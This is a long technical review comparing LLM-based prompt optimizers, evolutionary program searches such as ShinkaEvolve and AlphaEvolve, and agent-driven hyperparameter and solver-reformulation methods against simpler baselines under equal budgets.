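The size of the budget can decide the comparison if the calls run out before reflection can improve the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, gave every method 250 calls to the model that answers the task's questions. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs, since its first pass over the validation data can use several hundred calls. Across seven tasks and five models, it averaged 59.9, compared with 61.0 for MIPROv2, 61.5 for OPRO and 59.0 for the starting prompt, which was just "You are a helpful assistant." These results are a reason to be wary of GEPA on a small budget, but they mostly measure its overhead rather than the quality of its rewrites.

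Liu and colleagues' own method, BudgetAPO, averaged 63.5. It uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary between questions, then sets how many questions to use for each comparison. Using more questions makes each comparison more careful but leaves fewer rounds in which to find a better prompt. With two new prompts per round, 250 calls allow eleven rounds if each prompt answers 10 questions, but only four if each answers 25.

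The same choice arises in generate-and-select. TRIPLE, a 2024 method by Shi and others, addresses only this choice. Zhou and Cheng (2026) explain in *Explore More, Validate Less* that TRIPLE starts with a ready-made pool of prompts and treats selection as best-arm identification, the problem of finding the slot machine with the best average payout in a fixed number of pulls.

The rule for dividing evaluations among prompts matters most when the budget is small. Suppose there are 32 prompts and 320 evaluations. Giving each prompt ten evaluations leaves a standard error of about 15 points for a prompt that is right 60% of the time, so a much worse prompt could easily be chosen. One standard alternative spends 64 evaluations per round and drops the worse half of the prompts each time. The last two prompts then have 62 evaluations each, which reduces the standard error to about 6 points, but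 a good prompt may be dropped after only two evaluations. With a hundred times the budget, even equal shares give every prompt 1,000 evaluations and a standard error of 1.5 points, so a better rule can improve the choice only slightly.

A more sophisticated rule for choosing which prompts to validate isn't always better. Zhou and Cheng used reflection to build pools of 100 prompts, checking each new prompt on only a few training questions, and then had enough budget to validate 20 of them fully. They chose the 20 either at random or with a small neural network that predicted which prompts would do well. Neither method was consistently better across five tasks and two models. Random choice is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because 20 prompts picked from 100 have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten best.

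Their design also suggests a cleaner test of reflection than comparing unmodified GEPA with generate-and-select. One pool would contain prompts written after reading failures, and the other prompts written only from random examples. Both pools would take the same compute to build, and the best prompt in each would be chosen by the same rule with the same number of evaluations. Any difference on held-out data would come from how the model wrote the prompts.

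## Whether evolving programs beats sampling them independently

Programs can often be scored more exactly than prompts, so luck in the scoring has less effect on which candidate wins. On a problem such as circle packing, methods can be compared directly by which one finds the better program for the same budget.

### From FunSearch to ShinkaEvolve

Evolutionary program searches all have a model rewrite programs from a stored population. They differ in how they choose which programs to rewrite, what information they give the model, and what they let it change.

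Later systems followed the pattern of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and others described in *Nature* in 2024. FunSearch evolves a single Python function that constructs a solution, whereas AlphaEvolve can change any blocks of code the user opens to it (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, *ImprovEvolve*, 2026). Beck and colleagues point out that even FunSearch had some elaborate parts. It divides its population into islands that evolve separately to preserve variety, favours high-scoring parents, and shows the model several parents at once so that the model can combine them. AlphaEvolve uses MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. ShinkaEvolve divides the work among several models, some of them cheap, often edits part of a file instead of rewriting it, and keeps a running summary of lessons from recent programs.

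Readers can learn little from these systems' headline results about which parts matter. Xing, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that FunSearch's best-known success came in 4 of 140 runs, and that the AlphaEvolve paper gives a single number for circle packing. Runs range in size from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to over 200,000 candidates for ThetaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues add that developers often neither test a system with each part removed in turn nor compare the whole system with something simpler.

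### Two baselines that ignore the scores

Gideoni and colleagues therefore set such systems against independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. For mathematical problems, independent sampling draws up to 2,000 programs.

Sequential conditioned sampling generates programs in generations of 20. Programs in the first generation are sampled independently. In later generations, the prompt for each program also contains three randomly chosen working programs from the previous generation, with their scores. The method does six separate runs of ten generations each, for 1,200 programs in all. The longer prompts make each program more expensive, so the same budget buys fewer of them.

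The method picks parents at random, but performance can still influence the new programs, because the model can see which of the three programs did best and may build on that one.

### Nine problems at $20 each

The first experiment used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same sparse prompt and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs per problem. The table shows seven of the nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, since AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger.

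| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
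| Heilbronn problem, spreading 11 points in a triangle | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

On the other two problems, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines tied. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four.

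The two baselines differ more when ties are excluded. Sequential conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and lost on three, while independent sampling won on two and lost on five. This is decent evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra parts add little to a method that already builds on earlier programs, but much weaker evidence that a method can do without earlier programs.

The main limitation is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. On circle packing it reached the best score in the table, but in a separate test with a similarly sparse prompt it reached that score in only one of three runs. Gideoni and colleagues estimated how often each baseline would match ShinkaEvolve by resampling the baselines' own programs, but this ignores how much ShinkaEvolve's result could vary between runs. They did, however, adjust ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults weren't competitive,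 and their $20 budget was more than the roughly $12 its developers spent on circle packing.

A later experiment partly makes up for the lack of repeat runs. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran sequential conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve three times each on the same nine problems and two others, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 200 programs per run. (This is a different Chen from the one who tested generate-and-select.) Sequential conditioned sampling had the better average on all 11 problems with ten generations of 20 programs, and on nine with 20 generations of 10. Three runs are still few, and a processor limit on ShinkaEvolve in four of the problems may have hurt its results, but a clear advantage for ShinkaEvolve at this budget now seems unlikely.

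### Heuristics and machine learning contests

Gideoni and colleagues' second experiment used ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten programming tasks. The goal in each is to find good approximate solutions to an optimization problem, and many of these problems are probably too hard to solve exactly. Each method generated 50 programs per task. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks.

If the methods were equally good, a given baseline would win eight or more about 5% of the time. The two results aren't independent, though, because both baselines were compared with the same ShinkaEvolve programs. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve loses time on partial edits, or that working strictly in sequence commits it to a poor approach. Either problem could matter much more in a search of 50 programs than in one of thousands.

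The third experiment used ten contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model. The comparison method was AIDE, an earlier program search by Jiang, Schmidt and others, designed for this kind of contest. AIDE keeps all its past programs and selects among them by score. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU per contest.

Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six of the ten contests, which is close to what chance would give. Independent sampling did so in two. AIDE and sequential conditioned sampling each scored well enough for five medals, but all five of the latter's were silver or better, compared with three of AIDE's.

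Programs written in one go almost never ran here, because the contest description left out details of the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let both baselines use error messages to repair each program until it worked. Even with this help, independent sampling did clearly worse than sequential conditioned sampling, which builds on earlier programs and beat it in seven of the ten contests.

### Experiments that favour evolution

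Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, searched for programs that divide a mobile base station's capacity among four groups of users with guaranteed speeds. The station can't meet all four guarantees at once, even with a perfect signal, so the program must continually choose which to meet. A simulator scores each program.

Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, all with Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone drew 64 programs from the same prompt. Evolution drew 16 and then made 12 rounds of four revisions, each starting from one of the four best programs so far. Prompting alone improved little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving. On new simulated conditions, the programs from prompting averaged 0.158 and those from evolution 0.327.

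The early flattening is expected from independent draws. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 16 would on average lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 about 2.3, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each further gain needs many more draws. A loop that starts each round from a better program can raise the average score of the new programs it generates.

Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.160 for prompting and 0.192 for evolution. With ten runs of each method, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.169 extends from just above zero to about 0.33. Evolution therefore probably helps here, but by an uncertain amount. Revision prompts also use more compute because they include the parent's code. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because prompting had already stopped improving much with more samples.

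A more serious problem is that each revision prompt in evolution contained a good program and a report on how it had performed, such as how often each group got its guaranteed speed. Prompting received neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the program from the effect of the report.

Both methods scored well below a rule that the researchers wrote by hand, which reached 0.613. Evolution raised the score to 0.677 when it started from that rule.

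### Separating the inherited program from the feedback

Yang and Shi designed their experiments to make this separation. Their loop edits either the starting program every time or the best program so far, and they tested both options with each of several kinds of feedback. Two of their nine tasks involve code. In one, a function must convert durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds, and in the other, it must convert file sizes such as "4MiB" into bytes. The starting function is four lines long and handles only the simplest formats. Each run scored the starting function and up to 11 proposals by GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives average accuracy on held-out cases over ten runs.

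| Feedback to the model | Durations: edit the start | Durations: edit the best | Sizes: edit the start | Sizes: edit the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | not run | 74% | not run |
| First four failures | 56% | 96% | 77% | 93% |
| Four dissimilar failures | 73% | 97% | 74% | 99% |
| Summary of all failures, with right answers | 64% | 97% | 88% | 96% |

Inheriting the best program helped far more than better feedback did. Showing the model four failures and having it edit the starting function lowered accuracy on durations. The model wrote code for the formats it saw and left out others it would have handled if it hadn't been shown the failures.

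Inheritance works in two ways here. The new program keeps the rules that already work, and the list of failures shifts to cases the program hasn't solved. The bottom row suggests that the second effect doesn't explain all of the benefit, since the model did much worse when it edited the starting function, even with a summary of every kind of failure. Yang and Shi accept that fully separating the two effects would require another control, in which the model edits the starting function while seeing all the failures in raw form.

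Differences in token use don't explain the result. When the feedback was the first four failures, inheritance used about 54% more tokens on durations but 37% fewer on sizes, where runs often solved every case and stopped early.

However, the tasks suit inheritance. Yang and Shi built most of them by leaving rules out of the starting program or prompt, so the model had to collect the rules over several rounds. Inheritance made no difference on a date-conversion task that the model could already do. On two public benchmarks for prompts, it added about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 22 on the seven main tasks.

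### What the tasks have in common

Evolution does best when an attempt reveals something that the model couldn't have known or worked out in advance. For example, even a highly skilled model can't work out which file-size formats a hidden test contains. In the base station problem, the prompt described the goal but omitted the formula that relates signal quality to speed. By contrast, a strong model asked to pack circles can write a complete optimizer on its first try, using standard numerical software. Independent sampling got within 0.2% of the best packing that way.

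Model strength probably matters too, and it differs between studies. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their baselines, while most of the evidence for evolution comes from smaller or cheaper models. Yang and Shi's results with Claude Haiku 5.5 fit this explanation, because the model scored 95% on durations without feedback and inheritance could add only about five points. On the kissing number problem, sequential conditioned sampling reached 438 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,200 programs, but 582 with the newer DeepSeek model and 200 programs in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but this gap is far larger than any between search methods in the $20 comparison.

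Accuracy didn't improve on three prompt tasks when Yang and Shi switched from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1 for writing proposals, and inheritance still added 38 points. The missing information on those tasks included arbitrary names and company policies, which a larger model can't predict any better than a small one.

### Whether inheritance is enough without a population

If evolving programs helps because each edit builds on a good program, a loop that keeps only one program should do about as well as one with islands and archives. Beck and colleagues tested this with Hill Sampling, which edits the best program so far and stores nothing else. They compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of model responses and three runs each.

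On circle packing, with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On Erdős's overlap problem, repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. They all got stuck at about the same score, possibly because the starting code looked only at integers below 250, while the best known sets contain much larger ones.

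Beck and colleagues then added other mechanisms to the loop on the Erdős problem, such as keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, evolving 64 separate populations and showing the model the output of its code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. In a longer search of about 36,000 responses, plain Hill Sampling reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 (lower is better).

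This result comes from one problem and one model, and Beck and colleagues used their own versions of the added mechanisms, which specialists might have tuned better. But other results point the same way. Kravatskiy and colleagues saw no benefit from several islands in preliminary tests of their own system. Xing and colleagues compared a simple loop, which edits the best program so far, with three island systems, using ten runs of 512 model calls each. Across eight combinations of model and problem, the simple loop's average was higher than OpenEvolve's in seven and CodeEvolve's in seven. It split evenly with ShinkaEvolve, whose prompts contained hints that the simple loop's did not.

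The best case for a more elaborate method is ExpEvolve, which Chen and colleagues built on sequential conditioned sampling. It uses a model to find ideas that distinguish high-scoring programs from low-scoring ones, such as refining a circle packing with linear programming. A selection rule then determines which idea the next program should add or drop, favouring ideas that have produced high scores while still trying others.

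With 20 generations of 10 programs, ExpEvolve's average beat that of sequential conditioned sampling on 10 of 11 problems and tied on the other. With 10 generations of 20, its average was higher on eight and tied on three. Some gains were large. On a problem about Hadamard matrices, ExpEvolve averaged 0.921 in the first configuration, compared with 0.664 for sequential conditioned sampling.

However, the budgets match only in the number of programs evaluated. ExpEvolve also calls the model to propose ideas, label every stored program and judge which ideas depend on one another, and Chen and colleagues leave these calls out of the budget. For the same money, sequential conditioned sampling could have generated more programs. At least 40% of ExpEvolve's programs also come from the simple baseline's procedure. In the one run that Chen and colleagues break down, idea-guided prompts produced 92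 of the 200 programs and 6 of the 11 new best scores, only slightly more than their share.

The evidence for inheritance is fairly good, and the evidence against islands is suggestive. It remains unclear how much selecting by score adds, because none of these studies directly compares editing the best program with editing randomly chosen ones using equal compute.

### Larger budgets and how to divide them

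A budget of C model calls can be split into T generations of N programs each, so C = T × N. Setting T = 1 gives independent sampling, and T = C gives a single chain of edits. Xing and colleagues tried every power of two in between for budgets up to 512 calls. They used small open models, three geometry problems and ten runs per setting.

Some inheritance usually helped. With 128 calls and the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the best division scored 0.119 higher than independent sampling on circle packing, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The gain was 0.102 on the problem of spreading 16 points so that the distances between them are as equal as possible. These figures somewhat overstate evolution's advantage, because Xing and colleagues picked the best division after seeing all the scores. On the second problem, the gain shrank to 0.016 once scores approached the ceiling.

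The best division depended on the problem. If V is the average score, Xing and colleagues found that the remaining shortfall roughly follows

log(1 − V) = β + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

The term with c determines whether it pays to mix depth with breadth. If c is zero, the best choice is all generations or all parallel samples, whichever of a and b is more negative. If c is clearly negative, the best choice can lie in between, at

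log T = ½ log C + (a − b)/(2c).

For the distance problem with Qwen3-8B, the fitted values are a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With 512 calls, the formula gives about 15 generations of 33 programs. On circle packing, c is close to zero and many ways of dividing the calls did about equally well. Xing and colleagues treat the formula as a description of their data, not a law that will hold for new problems.

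Their explanation is that each problem has one good family of algorithms, which the model proposes more often on some problems than on others. When the model rarely proposes that family, a search needs many independent attempts to find it, and further edits help only after that. A single chain of edits can get stuck, as several of theirs did.

One remedy is to run ten chains in parallel and divide the calls among them. Even when Xing and colleagues chose the next chain at random, the average beat a single loop's in six of eight cases. They prefer to allocate calls with a bandit algorithm, which gives more to chains that look promising while still trying the others. It beat random choice in six of eight cases, but the margins are uncertain. With Qwen3-8B on the Heilbronn problem, it raised the average from 0.715 to 0.874, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.174.

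Starting a new run can also be better than continuing an old one. On one of the tasks Oved and colleagues tested, the best number of iterations was well below the usual number, so new runs would have been a better use of the calls.

Evidence from much more expensive searches is thin. Gideoni and colleagues cite work by Tsoukalas and others on formal proof, in which a very simple evolution loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. Those experiments cost hundreds of dollars each. Proof search is a hard test for any loop because the proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, with no score for being close. *LeanMarathon* (2026) explains that AlphaProof Nexus, the full system of Tsoukalas and others, addresses this by having models rate unfinished proofs and storing those proofs in a population. AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 problems posed by Erdős and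 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

Those totals are for the full system, so they don't show how many problems the simple loop would have solved. The comparison is also between a simple loop and an elaborate one, so it supports the case against complicated methods at larger budgets but doesn't test independent sampling.

### An experiment with four methods

The missing experiment would compare independent sampling, sequential conditioned sampling, editing the best program so far, and a full system such as ShinkaEvolve. All four would use the same model, prompt and evaluator, and the experimenters would plot scores against dollars spent, counting every model call. The problems should include some where the evaluator's feedback contains facts missing from the prompt and some where it doesn't. At least one model should be among the strongest available, since none of the comparisons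 above used one.

The O-RAN results suggest how many runs this would take. Each method would need about 18 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between prompting and evolution in those results, and about four times as many for a gap half that size. At $20 a run, 18 runs of four methods on nine problems would cost about $13,000, which many research groups could afford.

If the full system outperformed the other two methods as the budget grew, its archives and islands would be justified. If editing the best program did as well as the full system and both beat independent sampling, building on earlier programs would be enough, without archives or islands. If independent sampling caught up with the others when the model was strong, evolution would mostly be useful for weak models.

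## How much of the gain comes from the problem setup

According to the setup view, most of the result comes from choices people make before a search begins, such as which candidates to allow, what knowledge to put in the prompt, and what to start the search from.

### The space of candidates

Gideoni and colleagues varied the search space and the search method separately for one of their nine mathematical problems, the uncertainty inequality. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. For functions of a certain kind, each of the two stays nonnegative beyond some distance from zero, and the product of these two distances can't fall below some constant. Any such function gives an upper bound on that constant, so the aim is to find a function with a small product.

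The usual formulation, which Novikov and colleagues took from earlier mathematical work, is limited to functions that are a bell curve multiplied by a weighted sum of four fixed polynomials. The program chooses only the weights. Each such function is its own Fourier transform, so there is only one distance to measure. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

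Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid the numerical errors that the original versions cause at high orders. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by a further 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from searching under the old one. The choice of search method made no visible difference under either formulation.

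This is a clean experiment, but the problem favors the view that gains come from the setup. It has so few weights to choose that every method reached the limit of the old formulation, and only a wider formulation could improve the result. In the kissing number problem, by contrast, the formulation allows at least 593 spheres, the number AlphaEvolve found, yet no method got past 438 for $20, so something other than the search space limited those searches.

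For three further problems, Gideoni and colleagues made the search space smaller instead of larger.

| Problem | Restriction | Best known to be possible without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | No radius above 0.1 | about 2.64 | 2.514 for all three methods |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | Step functions with only 10 steps | about 0.963 | 0.868 for ShinkaEvolve, 0.867 for the baselines |
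| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | Step functions with only 10 steps | 0.3809 | 0.3824 for all three methods |

These results support the claim that different methods perform equally well when the search space limits them. But a search is expected to do worse when its best answers are excluded. Restricting the space doesn't show that these problems had a better formulation to find, as the uncertainty inequality did.

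### Hints in the prompt

There is less evidence about prompts. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing three times with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, and three times with a minimal prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the default prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt.

Six runs are too few to give a good estimate of how much hints help. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would be among those four 20% of the time. The result is still a good reason to give competing methods the same prompt.

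The same hints seem to have hurt the two baselines. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential conditioned sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes they had seen ShinkaEvolve make, which other methods may not make as often. If so, even an identical prompt may favour one method over another. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, and with that help independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's published result in 1,000 samples.

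### A head start from the default settings

A search that starts from a good candidate can look efficient before it has improved on that candidate. The clearest example is the search for hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as how fast a model learns or how large it is. Several systems use a language model to propose these settings, on the theory that its existing knowledge of what tends to work will reduce the number of trials needed.

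*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight tabular datasets, with five runs on each. The LLM advisor, Claude Haiku, saw a description of the dataset and the results so far and proposed one configuration at a time. The paper compared it with random search and several classical optimizers, which use statistics to decide what to try next.

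After one evaluation, the advisor's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. But the 88.7% came from a fixed default configuration that a person chose. Like earlier systems, the advisor tests this default first, before the language model proposes anything. Both scores come from cross-validation, which means training on part of the training data and testing on the rest, in rotation.

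Over the full budget of 12 evaluations, Haiku's own proposals added 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation. On held-out data, the change was −0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.19. Rodrigues and colleagues also gave random search the same default. The advisor then led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, but it had lost that lead by the fifth and trailed by 0.37 points after the twelfth.

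Most of these datasets left little room for any method to improve. On seven of the eight, the default, the advisor and the main classical optimizers scored about the same on held-out data. The exception was a vehicle-classification dataset, where random search reached 82.4% while the advisor stayed at 73.3%, close to the default's 73.5%. The advisor, Haiku, kept proposing sensible configurations near the ones it had already tried.

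Stronger models did better on that dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0%, though five other models, including GPT-5-chat, scored between 73% and about 75%. Sonnet's average cross-validation score after 12 proposals was 89.9%, slightly above the roughly 89.5% that random search reached in 12 evaluations with the same default. So the claim that the model adds nothing is well supported for Haiku but not for the best models, although the evidence for their advantage comes from a single dataset.

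The base station experiment in the previous section shows a similar effect in program search, where most of evolution's best score came from the hand-written rule it started with.

### Autoresearch and classical optimizers

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy's project autoresearch popularized a simple version of the self-improvement loop. A coding agent gets a short script that trains a small language model. It edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text it wasn't trained on better than before. The agent can repeat this for hundreds of rounds if nobody stops it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces the pattern to a fixed dataset, a fixed metric and one file the agent can edit.

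Here, a human still provided everything the setup view emphasises. Karpathy chose the data and the metric, wrote the agent's instructions, and supplied a training script that already worked well. But the agent can change anything in that script, so it has far more options to search than a list of settings would give it.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare nine methods. They extracted 14 settings from the script automatically and chose the permitted range of each by hand. Most methods could change only those settings, but one agent could rewrite the code. Every method started from Karpathy's defaults and had 24 hours of GPU training time, with three runs each. The table shows the main results in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The starting script scored about 0.991.

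| Method | What it can change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| TPE, a classical optimizer | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, a classical optimizer | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur, CMA-ES with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
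| Centaur, CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The classical optimizers clearly beat the agents when both were limited to the 14 settings. One reason is that many configurations crash the training run because they need more memory than the GPU has. TPE learned to avoid these, crashing in only 11% of trials, compared with 56% for random search. The Qwen agent hardly ever crashed, but only because it barely changed the default settings.

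The same Qwen model improved the starting score by about 0.010 when it could edit code, compared with less than 0.001 when it could not. This supports the view that gains come from the problem setup, since the model, budget and starting point stayed the same and the main change was the search space. A much smaller Qwen model gained nothing from being able to edit code, so a larger search space helps only if the model can use it.

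But the table also contains evidence against the strong version of the setup view, that the search space decides the result. The agent that edits code can reach every configuration available to TPE, and many others, so on that view it should have won. Classical optimizers matched the Qwen agent's result in about a quarter of the training time. The agent's real disadvantage was larger, because Ferreira and colleagues didn't count the time the language models took to respond.

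Claude Opus 4.6 closed most of this gap. Ferreira and colleagues describe it as falling short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs of either method, so three runs are too few to tell which is better. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and a current one might well beat TPE.

The best method, Centaur, keeps the human-made list of settings and combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, and in 30% of trials the language model is given the optimizer's internal estimates and can override its proposal. In one run, the language model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES would have had to find such changes by trial and error. When the language model controlled 80% of trials, the results were worse than with CMA-ES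 alone.

### Whether agents do more than tune numbers

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that settings are the wrong thing to test, because an agent's value lies in ideas that nobody listed in advance. The evidence comes from 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out over 27 days. Li sorted the experiments by architecture, meaning the combination of the pretrained model that processes each video and the component that tracks changes over time. Differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and differences in settings within an architecture for 6%.

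The 94% depends heavily on which architectures the agents happened to try most often. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell to 50%. More importantly, the figure measures how much architecture matters for the task, not how much the agents contributed. Li repeated the analysis on a second collision dataset using 31 random configurations and no agent, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation.

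The comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. This suggests the agents found good architectures sooner, but the only random baseline was small, with 172 experiments. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, without explaining how the agents could have reached 0.985 after 50 experiments.

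The agents made most of their choices from predefined options. Li's formal search space lists six pretrained models, five components for tracking changes over time, and fixed options for the rest. The agents went beyond it once, by combining the outputs of three pretrained models, and the best version of that idea ranked tenth. People also had to fix bugs, one of which had caused 8,730 experiments to use the wrong split of the data. Li attributes most of the improvement over the full campaign to bug fixes rather than to the search.

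Other papers give better examples of agents changing more than numerical settings. The agent in *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) introduced new architectures and optimization rules for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an agent traced slow training to the software that computes attention. These contributions would be hard to express as a list of settings, but that doesn't show they are worth more than classical tuning. *Auto-FL-Research* acknowledges that stronger causal claims would need classical searches with the same budget on more tasks.

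### Dividing the task by hand

The strongest objection to the view that much of the gain comes from the problem setup is that models may come to choose the setup themselves. So far, people have usually made the important changes to it, as in ImprovEvolve.

Kravatskiy and colleagues thought that writing programs like AlphaEvolve's is too demanding for the language model, because each program has to find a starting arrangement, improve it and escape from dead ends. In ImprovEvolve, the model writes three separate functions instead. One creates an initial solution, one improves a given solution, and one disturbs a solution by a chosen amount. Kravatskiy and colleagues wrote the fixed procedure that runs these functions. It creates several initial solutions and improves each, then repeatedly disturbs and improves the best one, keeping any change that helps.

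The ImprovEvolve paper compares its method with GigaEvo, the evolutionary framework it builds on, using the same time limits and three runs of each. When the task was to pack 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the larger hexagon's side averaged 3.9261 with ImprovEvolve and 3.9309 with GigaEvo alone. ImprovEvolve also did better on the second autocorrelation inequality, averaging 0.9494 against 0.9430. Both differences are statistically significant, though the second only barely. This is good evidence that a human redesign of the task can help the same search, although the redesign also added basin-hopping, a well-known optimization technique that GigaEvo's programs would have had to come up with themselves.

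An expert then edited the evolved program for the autocorrelation problem so that it could start from AlphaEvolve's solution, a function with 50,000 steps, and refine it to 1.6 million steps. This raised the bound from 0.96102 to 0.96258, a record at the time. The 0.96102 figure is a later AlphaEvolve result than the one in the $20 comparison. Without this help, ImprovEvolve had reached at most 0.9512, so most of the difference between its two results came from a better starting point, and the rest from a larger search space and other small edits.

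Kravatskiy and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with Gemini 3 Pro, asking it to adjust the constants in the evolved hexagon program. The result worsened from 3.9245 to 3.9270. When Gemini edited GigaEvo's program, the hexagons overlapped. One of its changes increased the random noise when it should have reduced it. But the team had asked for small edits, not a new formulation, and they expect an agent that tests its edits to do better.

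### Models that rewrite the formulation

Some newer systems let the model choose more of the setup. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compared general coding agents with ReEvo, an evolutionary search that modifies one solver component chosen by a person. The agents could decide which parts to change. In scheduling jobs across a series of machines, four agents had average gaps of 0.45% to 1.08% from the reference solutions, compared with 1.94% for ReEvo. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system in which the model revises the search strategy during the search, but the evaluator is still supplied with the task.

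Two projects from the summer of 2026 go further and ask a model to reformulate the problem. Both concern general-purpose solvers, which search for a solution to a problem described as variables and rules. A problem can have many correct descriptions, and a solver takes far longer on some than on others. Finding one the solver can handle quickly normally takes an expert.

*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to evolve the problem descriptions given to a solver. It used a second prompt to interpret the solver's statistics and suggest why a description was slow. On large instances of the travelling salesman problem, the solver took about 3.9 seconds with the evolved description and 8.3 seconds with the best description written by human experts. The largest gain, a factor of 5.5, was on a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with only four test instances.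 On job scheduling, the time fell by 13%.

This shows that a fairly small model can do some of the reformulating that people used to do. People still supplied a starting template, training instances and the optimal values for checking candidates. Yuan and colleagues' main comparisons lack a control in which GPT-5.4-mini writes the same number of descriptions independently, so they can't show how much of the gain came from evolution.

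Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) included that control in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite descriptions of eight problems and compared ten ways of choosing which earlier attempts, if any, to show it. Each method had 100 attempts per run and three runs per problem. Independent sampling, which shows no earlier attempts, made the solver 1.99 times as fast on average on held-out instances (95% interval 1.27 to 3.18). The best loop made it 2.26 times as fast (1.44 to 3.65), but the two intervals largely overlap. Independent sampling had the highest median of the ten methods.

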